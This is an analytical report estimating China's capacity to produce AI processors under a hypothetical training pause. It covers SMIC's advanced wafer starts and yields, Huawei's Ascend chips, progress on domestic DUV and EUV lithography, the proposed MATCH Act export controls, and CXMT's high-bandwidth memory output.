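Epoch AI's 70% is an assumption, but it has some support. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, drawing on research by the think tank CSIS, gives a yield of 20% for SMIC's 7 nm process and applies it to the 910C. For a die of that size, a 20% yield implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre, close to the 0.26 in Epoch AI's example. The 20% yield is probably for N+2, however, and N+3 is newer and more complicated, so its defect rate could be higher.

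TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that low yields would keep N+3 from being viable for large data-centre chips. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei's 950PR was already in mass production that quarter. Low yields might make a chip unprofitable for a company that competes with TSMC, but Huawei's customers have few alternatives and have accepted price rises of about 20% for the 950PR. Low yields therefore seem more likely to reduce Huawei's output than to stop it.

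The formula can also be too pessimistic. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than random scattering would. Designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. The 20% figure covers only fully functional chips, so the share of usable chips may be higher.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC starts

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis study, forecast that SMIC would be able to start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this forecast conservative. CSIS's industry sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 a month by the end of 2025.

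The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower number in February 2026. According to Reuters' summary, *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), China was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. An estimate from the bank UBS also points to a low figure, since it puts China's capacity at 28 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and 7 nm can only be part of that.

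The estimates may differ partly because some count machines and others count wafers. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, as saying that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so some of the key equipment might not form production lines in 2026. A count of machines would include that equipment even if it produced no wafers. For 2026, it seems safest to use 20,000 as the low case and 60,000 as the high case.

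Nikkei's targets look very ambitious beside SMIC's own plans. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that SMIC expected to add about 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity in 2026 across all its nodes. To go from 20,000 advanced wafers a month to 100,000 in two years, China would have to add that much advanced capacity each year. The 2030 target is larger than SMIC's entire capacity at the end of 2025, which was 1.059 million 8-inch wafers a month, equal in area to about 470,000 of the 12-inch wafers that advanced chips use.

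#### What SMIC's results show

In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC's revenue passed $3 billion and it used 93.7% of its capacity (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter, its revenue was $3.19 billion and its factories were close to full (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

James attributes most of the second-quarter growth to chips other than AI processors. Zhao said that third-quarter demand for "AI-related" chips was ahead of expectations, but his examples were power-management, controller and specialty memory chips, which go into AI servers but do not do the arithmetic. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) attributes 17% of second-quarter revenue to smartphones and 44% to consumer electronics, but it does not separate old nodes from new ones, so it is not much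 help in estimating AI processor output.

The results suggest that SMIC has little idle capacity. Zhao said the industry expects a severe shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. If SMIC's advanced lines are as full as its other lines, it can make more AI dies only by adding machines, improving yield or making fewer other chips.

#### The effect of an eight-month cycle

A long production cycle delays chips but does not reduce the number that a factory with constant capacity finishes each month. When capacity is growing, output lags behind it, because the chips being finished reflect the capacity of eight months earlier. If SMIC's capacity grew from 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a month over a year, its output at the end of that year would be about 17% below its capacity. If capacity grew fivefold in two years, output would be about 40% below.

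The Chinese chips finished during a two-year pause would come from wafers started between eight months before the pause and eight months before its end. A production line that opened in the last eight months would add no chips before training resumed. The eight-month production cycle also slows improvements in yield, because engineers have to wait to see whether a change has worked.

### Who else needs the wafers

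Huawei's phone chips compete with its AI chips for SMIC's advanced wafers. At Epoch AI's assumed yield, a wafer provides about 320 phone processors but enough dies for only 25 Ascend 950s. Patel and colleagues think this is why SMIC had given Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity by September 2025. But Huawei could choose to make fewer phone chips. Other Chinese phone companies, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still use TSMC, so SMIC does not have to make phone chips for the whole country.

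Other AI chip designers also want SMIC's wafers. Cambricon is targeting 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). TrendForce estimates that the 590 uses SMIC's N+2 process.

The table estimates how much of SMIC's capacity remains for Huawei's AI chips. It assumes that Huawei needs 30 million phone processors a year, since Epoch AI puts its phone shipments in the tens of millions. It also assumes that each Cambricon chip has one 800 mm² die, a deliberately demanding assumption. Finally, it assumes that all the chips have 0.26 defects per square centimetre and that 80% of Ascend packages succeed.

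| Wafers per month | Low capacity | High capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All advanced wafers | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Phone processors | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| Cambricon chips | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Left for Ascend | 7,000 | 47,000 |
| Ascend 950s supported per year | 1.7 million | 11.4 million |

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, so SMIC has enough wafers in both cases, though the margin is small in the low case. If N+3 had twice the assumed defect rate, the wafers left for Ascend would be enough for only 600,000 chips, and logic would limit production.

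Some evidence suggests that advanced wafers are already scarce. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than China's ability to design chips. That can be true for a small designer with no guaranteed share of SMIC's output even if Huawei has enough dies.

The 950PR accounts for half of Huawei's expected 2026 output, and Epoch AI thinks it uses ordinary low-power memory that China makes in quantity. If so, a shortage of HBM can't be limiting its production. Tom's Hardware expects demand to exceed the 750,000 that Huawei plans to make, so the limit may be packaging or N+3 wafers. The capacity estimates don't separate N+3 from the older N+2 process, so SMIC may have plenty of N+2 capacity but not enough N+3.

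### Factories linked to Huawei

Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer that year. They cite reports that factories they believe Huawei owns and runs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. Tom's Hardware makes a similar claim about two dedicated Huawei plants once they are fully operational, but notes that their ownership is unclear.

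By early 2026, the Huawei-linked companies PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao were still building pilot lines and development capacity, so these forecasts were probably too optimistic about timing. In August, James still described SMIC as the only Chinese company mass-producing 7 nm-class logic.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may be closer to production. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong is expected to make several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At Epoch AI's assumed yields, 3,000 wafers a month would supply dies for about 700,000 Ascend 950s a year, after packaging losses.

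Adding these factories' planned capacity to SMIC's total on the basis of equipment purchases risks counting the same machines twice, because the tools may end up at SMIC. CSIS's sources said that the chipmakers SiEn and Pensun, as well as Huawei's Dongguan factory, could legally acquire tools that SMIC needed. They also said that SiEn and Pensun had promised to use the tools only for older kinds of chip. Wafers leaving a new factory are better evidence than purchases, and a teardown that found a 7 nm-class die from a maker other than SMIC would be better still.

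### The stock of dies from TSMC

Much of Huawei's recent output relied on dies that SMIC didn't make. US rules bar TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, but Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. SMIC would need about 200,000 wafers, or 17,000 a month for a year, to make that many dies of the 910C's size at the yield in Epoch AI's example.

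SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so those chips needed roughly 2 million dies, or about 2.5 million allowing for packaging failures. The stock of dies from TSMC could have supplied both years on its own, so these totals don't show how many dies SMIC made.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by June 2026, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. Estimates for a pause that begins in January 2027 should therefore assume no remaining stock.

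Losing these dies may not reduce output much. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to finish. Some of the surplus may still be available. Huawei could also find another way to buy from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believed it was still using shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and server processors, which would leave more of SMIC's wafers for Ascend. If a teardown found TSMC dies in an Ascend 950, the estimate of zero would need revising.

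### When logic could become the limit

The estimate depends mainly on memory, which is a tighter limit than logic for most of Huawei's other chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone, but more than 5 million if it had enough memory for every advanced die. The higher figure is roughly what 60,000 wafers a month would yield if all were used for the 910C. If the United States relaxed its controls on HBM, logic could quickly become the limit, though Huawei would by then be making several times as many chips as it does now.

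Huawei could reach that point without imports by using less memory per unit of computing power. Epoch AI notes that this would require more logic per chip and could make SMIC's wafers the bottleneck. Making more chips like the 950PR, which uses ordinary memory instead of HBM, would have a similar effect. A growing stock of finished logic dies without memory would show that logic was still plentiful. If memory stocks grew while Huawei cut its phone production or competed with Cambricon for wafers, logic would be the more likely limit.

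In the longer run, Chinese memory makers could expand enough that the supply of logic chips, rather than memory, limits AI processor production. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI calculates that they could supply enough HBM for Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. An Ascend 950 is equivalent to about half an H100. If SMIC's transistor density rose by 20% but its defect rate and the computing power per transistor stayed the same, making that many would take roughly 65,000 to 100,000 wafers a month before packaging losses. That is more than SMIC's entire estimated advanced capacity for 2026, which it also uses to make phone chips. Whether SMIC could add enough capacity depends on how many more foreign lithography machines it can get and how soon Chinese ones can replace them.

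## Judging when Chinese lithography machines could lift the limit

Chinese-made immersion DUV machines, which shine light through a layer of water to print finer patterns, might add useful capacity at SMIC as early as 2028, though past experience suggests the mid-2030s. Chinese EUV machines probably won't make chips in volume before the late 2030s. A two-year pause would end before either made much difference. During the pause, SMIC would have to rely mainly on machines from ASML, the Dutch company that makes nearly all immersion machines and all commercial EUV machines.

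### What an EUV machine has to do

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for immersion DUV, so it can print the finest patterns in fewer exposures. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machines must use a vacuum, and mirrors instead of lenses.

As Potkin, in *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, explained for Reuters in December 2025, ASML's machines make the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. The tin becomes plasma at 200,000°C and gives off EUV light, but most of that light never reaches the wafer. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of it, and the light bounces off roughly eleven surfaces on the way:

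share of light that reaches the wafer = 0.7¹¹ ≈ 2%

If each surface reflected 65%, the share would drop to 0.9% and every exposure would take more than twice as long.

One of those surfaces is the mask, which has to be almost flawless because a defect in it can print on every die. The stage that carries the wafer must move fast and still keep the layers aligned. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) gives 330 wafers an hour and an alignment error of 2.5 nanometres for ASML's best immersion machines. The resist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, has to react to the little light that reaches it and leave lines with clean edges.

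A working light source solves only the first of these problems. A production machine needs all its parts to work together for months with few stops.

### From prototype to fleet

Any new lithography machine goes through roughly the same stages. It produces light, exposes test wafers, becomes reliable and accurate enough for a factory, and then makes chips for sale. The manufacturer then has to build enough machines to affect chip output. The table compares ASML's EUV machines with the two Chinese efforts. Most of the ASML dates come from AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

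| Stage | ASML's EUV machines | Chinese EUV | Chinese immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 2001 | Early 2025 | By September 2025 |
| Machines for test wafers | 2006–2008 | No exposed wafer reported | SMIC testing since September 2025 |
| Fit for a factory | 2017 | – | No published speed or alignment figures |
| Chips for sale | 2019 | – | Target of 2027 |
| Fleet | Hundreds shipped | – | About 20 machines planned for 2027 |

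ASML's slowest step was getting from a complete prototype to a machine for high-volume production. It built its first full prototype, the NXE:3100, in 2010 but did not ship a high-volume model until 2017. Weak light sources caused part of the delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the sources in early NXE:3100s delivered up to 11 watts while exposing wafers in 2012, and even the 125 to 150 watts of the first NXE:3400s was far too little for high-volume work. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* notes that ASML introduced 250-watt sources in 2018 and 2019.

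### China's EUV programme

The prototype that Potkin described is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes involved. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

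Two anonymous people supplied most of this account, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government commented. Many later articles repeat it without adding evidence. In October 2026, Richard Yu, a Huawei executive director, told foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). His statement supports the existence of the programme, but he gave no date, and it doesn't establish what the Shenzhen machine can do. When Tom's Hardware reviewed the programme in August, the machine had still not exposed a wafer.

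The machine's weakest part seems to be its optics. Potkin's sources said researchers had struggled to obtain optical systems like those the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML. The team salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. This is a reasonable way to build one research machine, but second-hand markets are unlikely to supply enough parts for a hundred.

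Other Chinese groups are working on light sources. One, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, has converted 3.42% of its laser energy into EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% that Tom's Hardware considers commercially viable. Another, in Harbin, uses an electrical discharge to help make the plasma that emits the light, and has reached about 100 watts, a sixth of the output of ASML's production sources. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* argues that discharge sources suit inspection better than lithography, and finds that only one EUV scanner, in 2011, ever shipped with a discharge source.

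In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed a third design but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, but it seems to have measured the power at the plasma, while ASML measures the power left after a mirror has collected and focused the light. Langdao expects to bring the source to market in three to five years.

### China's immersion DUV machines

China is much closer with immersion machines. In July 2026, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company. It had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, a startup linked to Huawei, and from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company. The Information had reported that the manufacturer planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT among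 the first customers.

Five machines for testing hardly amount to mass production, the term Potkin's source used. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that making a handful is different from making machines that can run thousands of wafers with acceptable yield, alignment and speed. Tom's Hardware says that delays at Japanese parts suppliers kept 2026 output to about five machines. A Taiwanese summary of Financial Times reporting, 聯合新聞網's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, adds that Yuliangsheng's projection lenses reportedly still came from Zeiss, probably through China's second-hand market.

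Even so, SMIC has reportedly used a Yuliangsheng machine designed for 28 nm chips to make 7 nm ones by multipatterning. If the machines can do this reliably, 20 of them would be a lot:

advanced wafers per month = machines × wafers exposed per hour × hours in use ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

Suppose that each advanced wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, and that a Chinese machine exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs half the time. Twenty machines could then handle about 18,000 wafers a month, close to the low estimate of China's entire advanced capacity in 2026. If they exposed 30 wafers an hour and ran a quarter of the time, they would handle fewer than 3,000. These speeds are invented, but they show why the missing performance figures matter more than the number of machines delivered.

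Chinese machines could also help before they are good enough for a chip's finest layers. SMIC could use them for the many coarser layers and keep its ASML machines for the hardest ones. Nobody outside the company seems to know which layers it has tried making with them.

SMEE's record is a reason for some caution. It has worked on lithography since 2002, but AI Futures Project finds negligible sales of the company's 90 nm machine. In December 2023, an SMEE shareholder announced a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post.

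### Tools for the other steps

A factory with more lithography machines also needs more tools to deposit films, etch them and inspect the results, and China has made more progress on these than on lithography. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese tools made up 35% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share was more than 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in measurement and inspection, and 18% in lithography, where most of the Chinese tools were for older chips or packaging.

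Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, was the world's fifth-largest by sales in 2025. SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's parent company, showed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade fair in March 2025. Since the end of 2025, Chinese factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

Purchases do not show how well the tools work at 7 nm, and industry leaders sound less confident than the sales suggest. In March 2026 the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC, together with a co-founder of SMIC, described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". They were asking for government support, which gave them a reason to stress the industry's weaknesses.

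### Imported machines and the people who service them

Chinese chipmakers still use ASML machines for nearly all of their lithography. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in China. Many of these make memory or older chips, so not all of them are available for AI processors. CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take a long time to limit those companies.

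ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The Dutch government also requires licences for the more advanced immersion models, but China can still get an older one, the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. The rules on servicing are even looser. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may. David Feith, a former US national security official, told senators in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) that this gap, along with allied sales of tools and components, was the main weakness in the controls.

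The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment for China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, its two main provisions would ban exports of immersion machines to anywhere in China and restrict sales, parts and servicing for SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, and that the Senate version lets the US government extend this deadline by up to 90 days. After that, Washington could apply its own rules to foreign-made machines.

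Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by 4 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to add the bill to the annual defence bill. It had not yet become law. Negotiators had also softened the servicing provision, so that companies would need US permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. The effect would depend on how often the administration granted permission.

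If the bill became law in late December, the allies' deadline would fall between May and August 2027. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) claims that yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance. It gives no evidence for that figure, and Chinese factories have been preparing with independent engineers and grey-market parts. But if the figure is right, yields would start to fall between mid-2028 and early 2029. Because SMIC takes eight months to finish a chip, most of the loss would come after the end of a two-year pause that began in January 2027.

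ASML's finance chief argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has billions of dollars in sales at stake, but its argument is plausible, since Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic machines whenever they could buy better ones, and toolmakers need factory data to improve. Feith replies that Beijing's drive for self-reliance long predates the controls. He has a point about motive, but this doesn't rebut the argument about factory data. The bill would probably mean fewer Chinese chips in the next few years but better Chinese machines somewhat sooner.

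### How the forecasts compare

AI Futures Project makes its forecast by asking when China reached a stage that ASML or the wider industry once reached, then adding the time that the rest of the journey took:

Chinese date = year China reached the stage + years from that stage to volume production

It judges the 2025 Yuliangsheng machine to be similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML built its first 7 nm-capable model eight years later, and TSMC began selling 7 nm chips made on such machines three years after that. The same intervals give 2033 to 2036 for China. For EUV, it matches the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, which gives 2037 to 2039 for China. A second version of the method counts from the beginning of each industry's efforts and gives the wider ranges in the table.

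Matching the Shenzhen prototype to an ASML machine requires judgement. The prototype has yet to expose a wafer, so it may be closer to ASML's 2001 prototype, which would put Chinese EUV production in 2044.

UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years but does not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) notes that UBS relies partly on a surge in Chinese patents, which are weak evidence of a working product.

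| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, from Potkin | – | Working chips by 2028 |
| People close to the project, from Potkin | – | Working chips by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Advanced machines probably after 2030 | Advanced machines probably after 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Nothing viable before 2036 |
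| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production in 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5 nm production in 2037–2044 |

The dates conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different events. "Working chips" could mean a few test chips. UBS puts China at roughly the stage ASML reached in 2004, when it shipped its first immersion machine. ASML needed about five more years to ship the NXT:1950i, the first model in its main immersion line, and that machine was still well short of what high-volume 7 nm production requires. UBS could therefore be right about immersion machines in general while AI Futures Project is right about the ones that matter most for AI chips.

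There are good reasons to expect China to develop these machines faster than ASML did. It knows which approach works, so it can skip dead ends such as the xenon plasma that ASML tried before tin. It has hired people who built the original machines, and it has older ones to take apart. Its main state chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, with lithography as an explicit target. AI may speed up the software and simulation work, and a training-only pause would still allow the use of existing models. China could also accept machines too slow and expensive for a commercial chipmaker, since it cannot buy better ones.

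Other differences from ASML would slow China down. ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and the German company Trumpf for lasers, both already world leaders, and it tested its machines with the best chipmakers. A delay in any one part can hold up the whole machine. Chinese suppliers also meet less than 1% of domestic demand for the resists used in several older kinds of DUV lithography, and they have barely begun work on EUV resists.

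ASML took 11 to 13 years to get from demonstration machines to commercial chips. On the generous assumptions that the Shenzhen prototype makes its first working chips in 2028 and that China then moves twice as fast as ASML did, China would reach volume production around 2034. If the first chips come in 2030, it would get there around 2036. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, thinks even that is unlikely. He told the Korea Herald that China could give a one-off demonstration but probably not build a high-volume machine within a decade, according to Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade*. Epoch AI's "after 2030" is therefore a cautious lower limit for EUV and a reasonable central guess for immersion machines that can do some advanced work.

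### What a pause of two, five or ten years would allow

If a two-year pause began in January 2027, only wafers started by about May 2028 would become chips before it ended. By then SMIC might have finished testing a few Chinese immersion machines. These could relieve a shortage on some layers, but nearly all of SMIC's advanced output would still come from ASML machines. Chinese EUV machines would contribute nothing, even if the government met its 2028 target.

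The forecasts differ most for a five-year pause, for which wafers would have to start by May 2031. If UBS's dates are right, Chinese factories could by then be adding domestic immersion machines in quantity, and foreign export controls would no longer limit how fast SMIC could grow. If AI Futures Project's dates are right, the first large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese machines would still be at least a year away. A model of a five-year pause should include both cases. In both, EUV would still be at the test-chip stage.

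After ten years, in January 2037, China could probably make as many 7 nm-class wafers as it was willing to pay for, using domestic immersion machines. It might also have its first production EUV machines, which would let it print denser chips. But it would have too few of them for large-scale production, and ASML and TSMC would have had the same ten years to improve. Stacking logic dies vertically could raise density sooner, without EUV.

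### Signs that a forecast is wrong

The best evidence would come from factories. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers made on an Aishengna machine, with published speed and yield, deliveries close to the 20 planned for 2027, and a first exposed wafer from the Shenzhen prototype before 2028. Any of these would suggest that Chinese machines could lift the limit sooner. Repeat orders from SMIC would be stronger evidence because they would show that the machines were worth using, especially if SMIC could still buy from ASML.

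Fewer than ten deliveries in 2027 would suggest that Chinese machines will take longer to lift the limit. So would continued heavy buying of ASML machines for advanced lines, or a new Japanese restriction that stopped production at Aishengna. If there is no EUV test wafer by the end of 2030, volume production before 2037 would be very hard to believe.

Announcements are much weaker evidence. In March 2025, Chinese media carried claims that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed them.

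## Estimating China's supply of high-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory makers will supply enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, roughly a sixth of the chips it expects Huawei to make that year. The rest use foreign HBM or ordinary memory. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM should be gone by January 2027. Growth during a pause would then depend mainly on how quickly CXMT, China's largest memory maker, converts its production to HBM. As of late November 2026, there was still no confirmation that any Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

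### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A factory prints DRAM dies on a wafer, etches tiny holes through the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between layers. The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres and cuts it into dies. It stacks eight or twelve working dies on a base die, which links them to the processor, and tests the finished stack.

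HBM gets its speed from a very wide connection, so it does not need the newest lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. China's lack of EUV machines is therefore less of a handicap in HBM than in logic. Stacking is the harder part. The dies can crack, warp or bond badly, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack:

stack yield = (chance that one layer survives stacking) ^ (number of layers)

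Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis study, that 70% of CXMT's eight-layer memory stacks survive the stacking process. That implies each layer has a 95.6% chance of being added successfully. At the same rate, 59% of twelve-layer stacks and 49% of sixteen-layer stacks would survive, but the real figures are probably lower because heat and warping worsen in taller stacks.

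They also estimate that only 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work before stacking, which makes the overall yield about 25%. CXMT must test the dies before stacking them. If it didn't, all eight dies would work in only about one stack in 4,400.

Export controls affect some of these steps much more than others. The table combines Epoch AI's list of stacking tools with details from Patel and colleagues and from Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025*.

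| Step | Are the tools under export control? |
|---|---|
| Printing DRAM as fine as CXMT's | Yes, under US rules from 2022 that also cover servicing |
| Etching the vertical holes | Partly: the American company Lam Research faces controls, Japan's Tokyo Electron does not |
| Filling the holes with metal | Yes |
| Thinning the wafer | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting it and bonding it to a carrier | No |
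| Stacking the dies | The newest HBM3 machines are restricted, but older ones can do the job more slowly |
| Inspecting the bonded dies | No |

The controls have not stopped CXMT from expanding, partly because it had stockpiled tools. Patel and colleagues add that Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building their own capacity to make the vertical connections and stack the chips, so a rule aimed only at CXMT would miss some of the work. But buying a tool doesn't bring the experience needed to run it well, and Wang and colleagues suspect that limited equipment and know-how are both holding down CXMT's yields.

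### What Chinese makers have achieved

The leading foreign makers of HBM are already mass-producing HBM4, which follows HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E. CXMT reportedly began mass-producing HBM2 in 2024, two years early, but Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers were for HBM at the end of 2025. In June 2026, they thought CXMT was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably.

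Around the end of August, sooner than this record suggested, CXMT reportedly began "risk production" of HBM3E, an early run before a process is fully qualified. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that limited production would begin within two months. Two people familiar with the plans put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix, the market leader. One of them said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027.

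Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, the survey behind the late-November assessment, also describes a CXMT plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM. The plant should open by the end of 2026 and handle about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could process all the HBM wafers that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start. If it is a stack, the plant could supply enough HBM for only about 90,000 Ascend 950DTs a year, at four stacks each.

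CXMT has no strong domestic rival in HBM. XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker, set out in 2024 to build a line that could make 3,000 HBM wafers a month, but no one has confirmed any output. Fujian Jinhua makes an older kind of DRAM, mostly for Huawei, and SwaySure is still building its factory. YMTC, best known for storage chips, is only testing ordinary DRAM. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it.

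### From wafers to Ascend chips

Epoch AI starts its model with SemiAnalysis's forecast of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. It treats each figure as the rate at the end of the year and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished Ascend chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that wafer starts held at 5,000 a month in late 2025 and then rose linearly between the year-end figures.

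| Year | HBM wafers a month at year-end | Share of CXMT's DRAM capacity | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | Wafers behind that year's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% | – | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | 75% | 111,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | 70% | 385,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% | 726,000 |

Multiplying the monthly rate at the end of 2026 by 12 would give 360,000 wafers, which would overstate the year's total by more than a factor of three. Epoch AI's two timing adjustments together cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four. Huawei's share of the memory falls because Cambricon, Alibaba and others will want more of it.

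The rest of the calculation is:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × gigabytes per die × HBM yield × Huawei's share × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

For 2026, I assume that each wafer holds 400 dies, which is reasonable for large memory dies. Each die holds 3 gigabytes, so eight make a 24-gigabyte stack, which Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives as standard for HBM3E. Like Epoch AI, I assume that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

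| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory before losses | 111,000 wafers × 400 dies × 3 GB | 133 million GB |
| Memory in working stacks | × 25% | 33 million GB |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's output | × 75% | 25 million GB |
| With XMC's output added | + 3.3 million GB | 28 million GB |
| Ascend 950DTs it could equip | ÷ 96 GB | 295,000 |
| Finished chips | × 80% packaging yield | 236,000 |

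This is very close to Epoch AI's 240,000, though a different guess about dies per wafer would have changed it. The estimate also depends on how much memory each chip has. The 950DT comes with 96 or 144 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes the 2026 chips have 96 because CXMT is more likely to be making eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones. If each chip had 144 gigabytes, the same supply of memory would be enough for only 157,000 chips.

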